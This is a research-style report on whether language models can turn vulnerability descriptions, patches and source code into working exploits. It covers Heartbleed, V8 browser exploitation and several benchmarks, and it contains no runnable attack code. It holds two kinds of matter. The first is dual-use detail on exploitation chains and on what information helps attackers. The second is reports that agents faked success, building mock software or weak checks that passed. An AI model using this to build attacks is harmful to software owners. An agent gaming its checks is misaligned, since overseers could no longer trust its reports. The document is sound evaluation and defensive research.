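# Whether language models can reconstruct working exploits from descriptions of attacks

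## What an attack description contains and what a working exploit needs

Developers of large language models can filter training data by removing chosen material before training, usually so that the model never acquires some dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists as drawbacks the cost of sorting very large datasets, sorting errors, and damage to the quality of the remaining data. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered data, several leading developers had publicly said by 2025 that they filter their data.

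Descriptive text, such as advisories, incident reports and lecture notes, explains a flaw or an attack without including a runnable attack. Operational text is exploit code and step-by-step attack instructions. Defenders depend on descriptive text, and a model trained without it would be of little use to an administrator who asks whether a server needs an urgent update, or to an analyst interpreting odd network traffic. A developer may therefore want to remove only the operational text from the training data, hoping for a model that can recognise attacks but not build them. However, a good description may already contain most of the attack, and a capable model may be able to write the missing program itself.

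### Heartbleed and its public documents

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, is a convenient example because it is old, widely taught and thoroughly documented. It is a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone make software do what it should not) in OpenSSL, a free library that web servers, mail servers and many other programs use to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL supported a "heartbeat", in which one computer sends a short message and a number giving its length, and the other sends the message back to show that the connection is still alive. OpenSSL did not check that number against the message's actual length. If a sender stated a far greater length, the server filled out its reply with whatever came next in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes per request. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted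 sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first.

The shortest public document is the CVE record, the entry for one vulnerability in a public catalogue, with an identifier and a short description. NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* describes Heartbleed in a single sentence. A reader learns from it which OpenSSL versions are vulnerable, that they mishandle heartbeat packets, that a specially made packet causes the program to read past the end of a buffer and reveal private memory, and that two particular source files are involved. The sentence doesn't identify which part of the packet matters, but it is still very useful to someone with the source code, because it narrows the search from a whole library to one small feature in two files. Below the description is a long list of links to vendors' notices and patches, and to several pages that NIST labels as exploits. A filter that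 evaluates pages one at a time could keep the record and discard some of the pages it links to.

An advisory is a notice from a vendor or database about which software has a vulnerability, how serious it is and what to do. In an advisory only a few lines long, OpenSSL (2014) gave the cause as a missing bounds check (a comparison between a length and the data actually there) and told users to upgrade or to rebuild the library without heartbeats.

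The patch, the code change that fixes a vulnerability, removes most of the remaining doubt. Henson's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* added 27 lines to the two source files and removed 13. The new code compares the stated length of a message with the length received and silently drops the message if they do not fit. Comparing code before and after a fix is called patch diffing, and here it reveals the condition for the attack almost directly. Any message that the old version accepted and the new version rejects triggers the vulnerability.

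Technical explanations give even more detail. Green's *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), published the day after disclosure, covers the format of the message, the faulty code, and what an attacker might collect, from passwords to the server's private key. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) also explains how a server's memory fills up, and therefore what is likely to lie next to the message. Both are descriptive text, since neither contains a runnable attack.

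Advice for defenders is hard to write without revealing how the attack works. Codenomicon, a security firm that found the Heartbleed vulnerability independently of Google, warned in its public Q&A page, *The Heartbleed Bug*, that exploitation leaves nothing unusual in a server's logs. It suggested comparing the size of each request with the size of its reply in network traffic instead. An analyst can use that advice to build an alert, but it is also a fair summary of the attack.

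A programmer with these documents had little left to do to write a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers a vulnerability, often only by causing a crash. Durumeric and colleagues built something similar but harmless for their internet-wide scans. They sent an empty heartbeat request, which patched servers ignored and vulnerable servers answered with only random padding. A working exploit has to gain something, such as other people's passwords, but that was not much harder. Durumeric and colleagues called Heartbleed "simple to understand and exploit", and in traffic records from four sites they found exploit attempts from almost 700 sources, the earliest less than 24 hours after disclosure. Many of these sources may have run someone else's program, since Green could already report exploit code in circulation on 8 April, so the attempts are weaker evidence of reconstruction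 than their number suggests.

The server's private key, which lets a thief impersonate the site, was harder to steal. Cloudflare had early warning, patched its own systems, and spent much of the next 12 days trying to steal keys from a vulnerable test server. Its engineers fully understood the vulnerability but found no key. They had a good explanation for this, which was that the server loads its keys early, at low memory addresses, and Heartbleed only reads towards higher ones. They concluded that theft was extremely hard on most servers of that type and probably impossible. Cloudflare then put up a vulnerable site and invited the public to try. Two people had the key about nine hours later, one after roughly 100,000 requests and the other after 2.5 million.

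Codenomicon had reported stealing its own keys without difficulty, so the engineers' reasoning had to be flawed. Cloudflare explained at least part of the flaw in a follow-up post. Fragments that can be used to recover the key appear in readable memory more often when a server handles a lot of encrypted traffic, and the company's test machine had handled little. The engineers lacked a realistic target, and better information about the vulnerability would not have helped.

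### A vulnerability behind modern protections

Heartbleed is an easy case in that the server itself sends the stolen memory to the attacker. A memory-corruption vulnerability usually only lets an attacker corrupt a program's internal data. The attacker then has to use that corruption to take control, despite defences developed over decades. Address randomisation puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory. Stack canaries are secret values placed next to sensitive data, so the program can detect an overwrite by checking whether they have changed. A sandbox confines the damage to one region, so the attacker also has to find a way out of it.

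Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested language models on 41 already disclosed vulnerabilities (N-days) in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received a short description and the complete patch. Models could mostly work out how to reach the faulty lines by reading the patch, and nearly every model reached them nearly every time. Models rarely went on to run code of the attacker's choice, although one non-public model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so for 18 of the 41.

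Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these vulnerabilities, even when the patch is already public, which also suggests that a competent reader couldn't simply copy the exploit out of the patch. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about proofs of concept, which show that someone can reach or reproduce a flaw but not whether an attacker could do any harm with it.

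*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started from a brief description and a five-line proof of concept (PoC). The PoC crashed only a debugging build of V8, which has extra internal checks; on the ordinary build it produced a harmless error. The model first had to find out what condition caused the fault. It then used that condition to read a little memory out of bounds, worked out from the result where other things were in memory, widened its access until it could read any address, and finally diverted the program into running a command. Address randomisation and the sandboxes were off throughout. When Wang and colleagues switched them back on, the model no longer got that far, although it had the same information about the vulnerability.

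### Four ingredients and two routes

Success in these cases drew on four ingredients, and it helps to keep them apart:

- **Information about the vulnerability**: where it is, what triggers it, what it affects. Advisories, patches and explanations supply this.
- **Access to the code or the target**: the source, a copy to experiment on, or a live system that behaves like the real one.
- **General exploitation skill**: knowing how to get from a crash to control, which carries over from one vulnerability to the next.
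- **Feedback from trying**: seeing what each attempt did, and having enough attempts.

Cloudflare's engineers had information, skill and many attempts, but failed because they lacked the right target. Most models failed the V8 tests because they weren't skilled enough, even though they had plenty of information.

Most published tests supply several ingredients at once to agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and try again. Lee and Brumley gave each agent the full source code, ready-built copies of V8, a debugger, and an automatic grader it could use any number of times within 300 turns. Wang and colleagues withheld the patch by default but provided a triggering input and let the agent reset the target after a failure. A high score under such conditions reflects everything the agent had. To measure how much the description contributed, a tester has to vary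 the description and hold the rest fixed.

Filtering training data affects a model's information and skill, but not its access or feedback, which depend on whoever is running the model. Its effect on information is only partial, because a description can reach a model through training or through the prompt, and a filter blocks only the first. Testers similarly distinguish closed-book tests, in which the model has only what it learned in training, from open-book tests, in which it is also given the relevant text. Heartbleed's CVE record is one public sentence that anyone can paste into a prompt, and an agent with web access can fetch it unaided. If a vulnerability became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, its description can reach the model only through the prompt.

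Deleting advisories from the training data would therefore keep little from an attacker who already has a particular vulnerability in mind. The stronger reason for concern about descriptive text is that a model trained on many thousands of advisories, patches and incident reports may learn which kinds of mistake lead to which kinds of attack, and at some point that knowledge starts to resemble skill. An open-book test on an ordinary model cannot show whether this happens, because the model has probably been trained on plenty of operational text too.

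### Recall and reconstruction

If a model produces a working exploit when given the CVE record for Heartbleed, that is almost no evidence that it can reconstruct exploits from descriptions. Exploits for Heartbleed have been on the public web since 2014, and the model may have reproduced one from memory. *SEC-bench* (2025) uses the term "data contamination" for such overlap between test cases and training data, which can raise scores through memorisation. The problem is common. For example, many of the vulnerabilities in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) predate the tested models' cutoffs, and the paper acknowledges that this may have inflated its results.

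The usual check for recall is to compare cases from before and after a model's training cutoff. *SEC-bench* has 15 vulnerabilities from each period. On the task of writing patches, one model did 6.7 percentage points better on the newer cases and the other did 6.7 points worse. With 15 cases in each group, 6.7 points is a single case, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) has a better split, with 58 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from before the cutoff and 42 from after it, and its agent had no internet access. Success did not depend noticeably on the date. This is decent evidence against pure recall, but it covers PoCs, not working exploits. Recent cases are often scarce. Of the 40 vulnerabilities in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), only three were recent enough to count as new for any of the models whose cutoffs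 are public.

Another approach is to design the task so that a memorised exploit fails. Lee and Brumley rearranged memory at random between rounds of grading, and 429 submissions that relied on a fixed address received no credit for it. From the transcripts, they judged that successful models used general techniques and patterns typical of a class of vulnerability, much as a human specialist would, rather than copying a known exploit. They do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

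Their observation shows a limit of both checks. A recent vulnerability or a randomised test rules out recall of the exploit but not of technique, which the model may have learned from exactly the operational text that a filter would remove. In the GPT-5.4 case, the vulnerability was reported in October 2025, after the model's cutoff, so the model cannot have memorised an exploit for it. However, general methods for attacking V8 had been public for years. Date splits can therefore establish that a model reconstructs attacks, but they can't show where it got the ability. Testing that requires models trained without the operational text.

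### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that a model with a clear description of the vulnerability needs only routine programming to write the exploit, as was more or less true of reading passwords with Heartbleed. If so, models should do much worse without the description, models of quite different strength should do about equally well with it, and a filter that lets advisories and patches through should prevent very little.

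A rival hypothesis is that the scarce ingredient is skill, which models learn from operational text. On this view, models can get from a crash to control because they were trained on many exploits and tutorials that show how. A model trained without those texts should then get stuck soon after triggering the vulnerability, even with the best description in its prompt. If this hypothesis is right, the developer's plan works.

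Under the last hypothesis, skill is scarce, but a model doesn't have to learn it from exploits. A model that can debug a large program, reason about memory and persist through hundreds of failed attempts might work out how to write exploits after training only on ordinary code and textbooks. Filtering exploits out of the training data would then help little, and probably less with each generation of models.

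The V8 results are strong evidence against the claim that descriptions suffice for well-defended software, since models given the same patch made very different amounts of progress. They do much less to separate the other two hypotheses. A stronger model is usually a better programmer, but it may also have learned more from the exploits in its training data, and either could explain the gap. The right hypothesis may also depend on the target, since descriptions may be enough for a simple flaw in a web application and far from enough for a browser. The cleanest test would take two models of equal coding ability, only one of which had ever seen operational text, and give both the same description, target and number of attempts.

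## Exploits written with and without the vulnerability description

An easier experiment is to remove only the description and keep the model, tools and target the same. If the success rate falls sharply, the description supplied much of the attack. Several groups have run versions of this experiment since 2024. The most quoted result is a very large drop, but most later tests found a much smaller one.

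### GPT-4 and 15 disclosed vulnerabilities

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, reported that GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 vulnerabilities (87%) with the CVE description and one (7%) without it. ("One-day" is an older word for N-day.) They took 14 from CVE records and one from an academic paper about attacks on databases. All were in open-source software, because the researchers had to install each vulnerable version in an isolated environment, and they left out any they could not reproduce.

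The agent was only 91 lines of code. It gave the model a web browser, a terminal, a file editor, a code interpreter and a web search engine. In the prompt, the researchers encouraged the model to be creative and to try another approach when one failed. They checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

The 87% figure counts a vulnerability as exploited if any of five runs succeeded. In a single run, GPT-4 succeeded 40% of the time. These figures are consistent, since five independent runs at 40% each would produce at least one success 92% of the time. The higher figure matters more for an attacker who can retry freely. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, had the same descriptions and tools but exploited none of the vulnerabilities, so even in this experiment the description was not enough by itself.

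Fang and colleagues concluded from the drop to 7% that finding a vulnerability is much harder for the agent than exploiting it, but their own breakdown complicates this. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If the description had helped only with finding vulnerabilities, the agent should have exploited most of the five. The description may also have helped with the attack itself, for instance by naming the page or input that mattered. Or the agent may have stopped too soon. It took about as many steps without the description as with it, although it had much more to do, and Fang and colleagues suspected that the limited length of text GPT-4 could process was part of the reason. If so, the 7% partly reflects a weakness of models in 2024.

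Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disputed the paper's conclusions within weeks and described the test set as small, public and made up mostly of common types of web vulnerability. Even with a set this small, chance does not explain the gap between 13 successes out of 15 and one. The 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 98% for 13 successes and near zero to about 32% for one. But 15 vulnerabilities, most of them in web applications, are a poor basis for claims about browsers or operating systems.

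A more serious problem is that the agent could search the web, where it might have found someone else's exploit. Fang and colleagues addressed the related worry about memorisation well by noting that 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff and that GPT-4 exploited nine of those, but a web search can return pages published after the cutoff. They also observed that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, so an attacker has to work out the steps, but instructions or exploits might have been available elsewhere online. GPT-3.5 had the same search tool and failed, which is weak evidence that searching was not enough, because GPT-3.5 was bad at using tools in general. Repeating the experiment without the search tool would have been a much better test.

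### Forty critical web vulnerabilities

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 critical-rated vulnerabilities in open-source web applications, all published in a six-week period in 2024. The team, which included three of the four researchers behind the GPT-4 experiment, criticised the earlier tests for covering too few tasks and types of attack. They gave the agents eight possible goals, such as reading a secret table in the database, logging in as administrator or making the site unresponsive, and counted an attack as successful if it achieved any of them.

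Zhu and colleagues also gave the agent the CVE description in what they called the one-day setting, but withheld it in the "zero-day" setting. A zero-day is normally a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about. All 40 vulnerabilities here were public, so the term means only that the agent was not told about them.

The published figures for GPT-4o contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues' results section gives best success rates over five attempts of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but their introduction gives 13% as the best rate with the description. If the results section is correct, the description raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, or about five vulnerabilities. They described the CVE texts as often brief and high-level, so an agent still had to explore the application to understand what they referred to.

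One of the three agents did better without the description. Its logs showed that, when free to look around, it found easier vulnerabilities than those in the CVE records. In another run, the agent had a description of a database flaw in one page of a payroll application but got in through a different flaw in the login form, and the grader counted this as a success. (Automatic graders can also pass attacks that did not work.) A test that counts any successful break-in will understate how much a description helps with a particular vulnerability, but it may still be a fair test of an attacker who wants to get into a particular site and doesn't care how.

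The best-equipped agent could also use sqlmap, a standard tool that automates attacks on databases through a website's input fields. When the agent had no vulnerability description, 68% of its successful attacks were of the kind that sqlmap makes easy. Much of the necessary technique was therefore in a program that anyone can download, which filtering a model's training data does not affect.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a later version of the benchmark with four newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives their success rates without and with the description. The last column gives the rates when the agent reviewed its failed runs and revised its own instructions and tools before trying again, with at most 16 runs.

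| Model | One run | Best of 16 runs | Agent that revises itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% → 16.9% | 15.0% → 27.5% | 25.0% → 32.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% → 26.1% | 20.0% → 37.5% | 37.5% → 45.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% → 15.8% | 17.5% → 30.0% | 27.5% → 40.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% → 16.8% | 15.0% → 27.5% | 32.5% → 32.5% |

The vulnerability description added only 2 to 8 percentage points in a single run, but 12.5 to 17.5 over 16 runs. Agents without it gained very little from extra runs, presumably because they kept looking in the wrong places. When agents could learn from their failures, the description's advantage stayed the same for MiniMax-M2.5 and shrank for the other three models. It disappeared for Qwen3-235B, but a single vulnerability is worth 2.5 points on this benchmark, so individual results are imprecise. Feedback from failed attempts seems to partly substitute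 for a description.

These 40 vulnerabilities date from 2024, so newer models may have been trained on their descriptions, or even on exploits for them. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) is a leaderboard that avoids this problem by using 100 unpublished web targets. The company that runs it sells security exercises for training AI. Agents get no source code and no hints. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22 of the 100 targets. An agent must complete a chain of four stages to get credit, so this score is not directly comparable with those in the table.

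### From the description to the surrounding code

The tests so far compare having a description with having nothing. Real attackers can usually get more than the description, at least for open-source software, because the patch and source code are public too. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured what each of these adds.

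The researchers sampled vulnerabilities at random from the CVE records of 2017 to 2024 until they had reproduced 100, which took more than 600 hours of work. The set has 31 cases of cross-site scripting (planting a script that runs in another visitor's browser), 26 of SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query), 17 of cross-site request forgery (making a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend), 14 of command injection and 12 of unsafe file upload. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old.

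Each model wrote a PoC from a single prompt rather than working as an agent, and the researchers ran it by hand. They repeated this three times and gave credit only if all three PoCs worked. Fang and colleagues had given credit for one success in five attempts. This difference alone could greatly affect the results, since a model that succeeds in 40% of independent attempts would pass a three-out-of-three test only 6% of the time. The effect was probably smaller here, because Zhao and colleagues minimized the randomness of the models' output, which makes repeated attempts more alike.

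The table shows the success rate at each step and the gain over the step before, in percentage points.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Gain | DeepSeek-R1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8% | | 8% | |
| Plus the patch | 13% | +5 | 20% | +12 |
| Plus the full files that the patch changed | 21% | +8 | 34% | +14 |
| Plus the other relevant functions, picked out by hand | 38% | +17 | 54% | +20 |
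| Plus guided prompts and feedback | 68% | +30 | 72% | +18 |

In three of the eight successes with the description alone, the description included explicit details of how to exploit the vulnerability. In the other five, it clearly stated the cause, such as the component and the input at fault, and the application had no further defences. Some official CVE descriptions are therefore close to operational text, and a filter that keeps every CVE record would keep these too.

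Zhao and colleagues then looked at why the models failed even with the description, the patch and the changed files. They attributed 86.4% of DeepSeek-R1's failures and 81.0% of GPT-4o's to missing "navigation context", the route through the application from a page that any visitor can open to the vulnerable code. For example, a vulnerable file may run only after another page has loaded it, and that page may load it only when a certain setting has a certain value. Someone who knows what is wrong with the file but not how to reach it cannot trigger the vulnerability. Many failures also involved missing context about the vulnerability itself, such as how the application cleans up input before using it (66.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 60.8% for GPT-4o). The categories overlap, and a typical failure involved both.

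These percentages show what was missing when a model failed, not necessarily what caused the failure. The next step of the experiment gives better evidence of the cause. DeepSeek-R1 had failed on 66 vulnerabilities, 57 of which lacked navigation context. When the researchers supplied all the missing context, its successes rose by 20. GPT-4o had failed on 79, 64 of which lacked navigation context, and its successes rose by 17. Missing context therefore contributed to some failures, but most of these vulnerabilities posed at least one other obstacle.

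The benefit of the extra code depended heavily on the type of vulnerability. For cross-site request forgery, GPT-4o gained 41 percentage points. Such an attack mostly requires sending the right request to the right place, so knowing the route gives the model most of what it needs. For command injection, each model gained only 7 points, or one vulnerability out of 14. The attacker's input there often passes through several functions that check or change it, and even with the extra code, the model still has to work out what will survive.

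Selecting the functions also took some skill. The researchers traced by hand how data moved through each application, then kept only the functions that mattered. The models did 9 to 13 points better with this selection than with the complete files, probably because the files contained a lot of irrelevant code.

The cause of the final gain is harder to identify because Zhao and colleagues changed several things at once. They broke the task into nine steps and added worked examples, some of which showed attack inputs and ways around common protections. They also let the models revise their answers after seeing how the code had handled them, for up to three rounds per check, with a person judging whether an attack had worked. The prompt therefore now supplied two items from this report's earlier list, exploitation skill and feedback, and part of the skill came as operational text. GPT-4o gained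 more than DeepSeek-R1, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to DeepSeek-R1 breaking problems into steps without being told to.

So the models lacked access to the code for the middle part of the ladder, and skill, feedback or both for the last part. Recall of published exploits probably played a small role. Given only a CVE number, the models wrote PoCs for the wrong software or the wrong flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database and the public archive Exploit-DB together accepted 23 of the new PoCs, which suggests that at least some had no published predecessor.

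### CyberGym and agents that can read the source

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a person decided which code the model saw. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the entire source code and let them search it. The benchmark has 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, nearly all memory errors in C or C++ programs. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs enormous numbers of random inputs until something crashes. An agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. Such an input is only a PoC, so none of the scores below is a rate of working exploits.

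The benchmark has four levels, and each adds something to the one before:

- **Level 0** has only the source code of the vulnerable version.
- **Level 1** adds a description of the vulnerability, with a median length of 24 words.
- **Level 2** adds a crash trace, a list of the functions that were running when a known PoC crashed the program.
- **Level 3** adds the patch and the source code of the patched version.

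At publication, an agent using GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks without the vulnerability description (level 0) and 141 of 1,507, or 9.4%, with it (level 1). The description therefore multiplied the success rate by 2.7. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that the crash trace and the patch raised it much further. The best level 1 results were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full set and 22.0% for GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, on a sample of 300 tasks.

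In one successful run, a description of two dozen words helped mainly by showing the agent where to look in hundreds of thousands of lines of source code. The description named a function that reads a certain image format and said which part of the file had to be too short. The agent searched the source for those names, read the function, and found a sample image among the project's test files. Its first malformed image did nothing, so it changed the image slightly and got the crash.

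The gain of 5.9 points could be misleading in either direction. The descriptions are better than many real advisories. Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the developers' own notes on each fix, kept function and file names where the notes had them, and excluded vulnerabilities whose notes were too vague. Level 0 is also strict, because the agent gets credit only if it triggers the one vulnerability that the patch fixed. A crash from another flaw that is still in the patched version counts as a failure, although a real attacker might find it just as useful. In a separate search of the current versions of 431 projects, where any new vulnerability counted, GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22.

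The gain was also smaller for recent vulnerabilities. Of the 142 that became public after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, the agent reproduced five without the description and eight with it. Descriptions may help more when the model already knows something about the vulnerability, but a difference of three is too small to conclude that. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared older and newer vulnerabilities at level 1 for four models and found no statistically significant difference for any model.

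An attacker may also find a public PoC, which seems to help considerably in producing a working exploit. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, agents attacking operating system kernels succeeded in 37 of 495 runs without a PoC (7.5%) and 113 of 495 with one (22.8%). Copying an old exploit could not produce these successes, because each run required the agent to reach a newly chosen location in memory. The other 382 runs with a PoC failed, since the agent still had to get from crashing the kernel to controlling it.

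Researchers disagree about which of CyberGym's levels is most realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) chooses level 1 because levels 2 and 3 give away parts of the solution. That is right for a developer who has just received a bug report and must reproduce the problem. For an attacker, Wang, Shi and colleagues have the better argument. Once an open-source project publishes a fix, anyone can read it, and many users will not have installed it yet. An attacker who reads the fix has everything in level 3 except perhaps the crash trace.

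### Scores of current models

Published scores at level 1 have risen quickly. An online summary titled *CyberGym* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 51%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 67% and Claude Mythos Preview at 83%, with one attempt per task. Sina's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (June 2026) reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. GPT-5.5-Cyber is an OpenAI model for security researchers.

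The descriptions and source code did not improve in that time. Adding the description raised GPT-4.1's success rate by about 6 percentage points, while the best models of 2026 scored about 75 points higher than GPT-4.1. Some of that gain may come from recall, since all 1,507 vulnerabilities were public by April 2025 and the comparison of older and newer vulnerabilities covers only 2025 models. Better agent software or larger budgets may also have contributed, but these factors seem unlikely to explain most of a change this large.

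These scores also leave little room for the other layers of information to improve results. A model that solves 85.6% of the tasks at level 1 can gain at most 14.4 points from the crash trace and the patch together. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that scores on several of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to the maximum, which hid a large difference in the models' ability to develop exploits. Zhao and colleagues and Wang, Shi and colleagues measured the gains from each layer on models from 2024 and 2025, so it would be a mistake to apply those figures to current models.

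Agents have also improved when given no description of the vulnerability. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the evidence on agents that find vulnerabilities in real software, using benchmarks with prepared targets only as supporting evidence. They concluded that since mid-2025 agents have been able to find vulnerabilities and prove them real without human help. Open-weight models could do the same in April 2026. In one case from October 2026, an agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro examined a production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports were true.

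That 94.5% is the share of the agent's reports that were correct, and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the agent missed, so the figure can't be compared with the 7% of Fang and colleagues or the 3.5% of CyberGym's level 0. It does show that attackers no longer need a description to find something to attack. An advisory still gives them a particular, confirmed vulnerability in a particular product without their having to search for it.

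### Why tests without the code give low numbers

The 8% that Zhao and colleagues measured with descriptions alone applies to a model that sees one paragraph of text and cannot open a file. It is not a measure of what an agent could do with the same paragraph and a copy of the program, so it offers limited reassurance to a developer deciding whether to keep advisories in the training data.

All the information that took DeepSeek-R1 from 8% to 54% was already public. The CVE record often links to the patch, the patch identifies the files it changes, and the remaining functions are elsewhere in the same source code. The researchers had to collect this material because the model could not. An agent can collect it without their help, as the image example shows, and can also run the program and observe the result. It might do this less well than a careful researcher, so a DeepSeek-R1 agent might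 not reach 54%. Still, if the software is open source, most of the information that separates the lower steps of the ladder can be found in a few minutes of searching.

The low figure is more relevant to software whose source code is secret. The attacker then has the description and perhaps a running copy, and must find the routes and checks by experiment. Private web targets are similar, except that the attacker has no description. The best model on BB Arena failed on 78 of 100 such targets.

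## Exploits from CVE records at scale, and how many were real

In most of the tests so far, people had set up the target before the agent began. That is impractical for the tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that become public each year. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built CVE-GENIE, a system that takes a CVE identifier and automatically tries to produce a running copy of the vulnerable software, an exploit, and a second program that confirms the exploit works. They ran it on 841 vulnerabilities in open-source software and counted 428 successes (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. An earlier project that they cite needed 43 experts and more than 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 memory vulnerabilities in Linux.

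Like most work in this area, the paper uses "exploit" for any program that triggers the vulnerability. Many of the 428 are therefore proofs of concept, and some only crash a program.

### How CVE-GENIE works

CVE-GENIE has four stages, run mainly by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In the first, an ordinary script follows the links in the CVE record to the project's source code and downloads the latest vulnerable version. It also collects the description, the type of vulnerability, the patch and any linked advisories. A model condenses all this into a summary and keeps any proof of concept or attack instructions it finds. If there are none, it outlines what an exploit might involve.

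The second stage rebuilds the vulnerable software. One agent reads the project's files and plans the installation, another carries it out, and a separate model reviews the log. The review is necessary because the installing agent sometimes cheated by building a mock-up of the software when an installation failed, and sometimes mistakenly installed the newest version instead of the vulnerable one.

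In the third stage, an agent writes the exploit and runs it against the rebuilt software. If the advisory included a proof of concept, the agent starts from it. Otherwise, it reads the source code and experiments. Another model then checks the log for signs that the exploit relies on a shortcut.

The last stage produces the confirming program, which runs the exploit and prints a secret string if the attack worked. In one of the paper's examples, a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library, lets a specially made input crash a program that uses it. The agent's first confirming program only looked for the error's name in the output, which an exploit could print itself. The reviewing model rejected that version. The second version checked that a vulnerable release was installed and that the error came from sqlparse's own code.

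Ullah and colleagues took 15 vulnerabilities that the full system could reproduce and removed parts of the system in turn. Without the reviewers, genuine reproductions fell to eight and false ones rose by 47%, which suggests that the other seven were false. A single o3 agent with the same information and tools reproduced none of the 15.

On 15 vulnerabilities where CVE-GENIE had already succeeded, it succeeded on 11 without the advisory, 10 without the patch, and nine (60%) with only the CVE description. That is far better than the 8% that Zhao and colleagues measured with descriptions alone, but CVE-GENIE still had the full source code and could run the software. The 60% is also probably too high for vulnerabilities in general, because selecting earlier successes made the 15 easy cases.

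Reconstruction accounts for only part of the 51% success rate, because about half of the 841 advisories contained a PoC that the agent could adapt. For the 25 most common vulnerability types, the published counts give success rates of 56% with a PoC and 43% without one. Yet the paper also reports that 231 of the 428 successes had no PoC, which would make the overall success rate higher without PoCs than with them. These figures are hard to reconcile, so how much a PoC helps is uncertain. Still, the system clearly reproduced many vulnerabilities whose advisories contained no PoC.

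### Where CVE-GENIE failed

In an early trial on 60 varied vulnerabilities, which the researchers checked by hand, the system set up the right software for 32, wrote a valid exploit for 16 of those, and produced a sound program to confirm the exploit for 15 of the 16. Setup failed in the other 28 cases, so the agent had nothing to attack. Repeated runs later raised the total to 38 out of 60, mostly because a second or third attempt at installation worked.

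In the large run, 198 of the 413 failures came from exceeding the limit of $5 or 45 minutes per vulnerability. About 80% of these hit the cost limit, with the agent stuck on writing the exploit in about 59% of cases and on building the software in about 41%. Ullah and colleagues also read the logs of 50 failures of all kinds. Many involved fragile installations, poor documentation or software that needed a lot of computing power. Memory errors, flaws that depend on precise timing and flaws that require clicking through a graphical interface were the hardest to verify.

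Success varied similarly with the kind of software. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of vulnerabilities in libraries, which are often easy to install, compared with 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs. It couldn't install Discourse, a discussion forum, because the project's setup instructions were on an external site that the agents couldn't open.

An installation failure is weak evidence about whether the model could have attacked the software. A real attacker's target is already running, although the attacker may still want a private copy to practise on. The 51% figure may therefore understate what the same models could do against live systems. But an attacker can't read a live system's logs or restart it after a mistake.

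The more basic uncertainty is how many of the 428 exploits were real. CVE-GENIE relied on models to judge its exploits and did not check that they failed against patched software. The reviewing models were generally better at rejecting bad work than accepting good work, so they will have discarded some valid exploits too. Ullah and colleagues studied 50 of the successes by hand to find out what had helped, but did not report a rate of false successes for the full set.

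### Exploits that never touched the target

In *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) looked directly for false successes. Their system, PoC-Gym, has an agent write a program that exploits a known vulnerability in a Java project. They tested it on 20 vulnerabilities with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The agent received the CVE description, the source code, and a goal and success test written by another model, and it had up to ten attempts.

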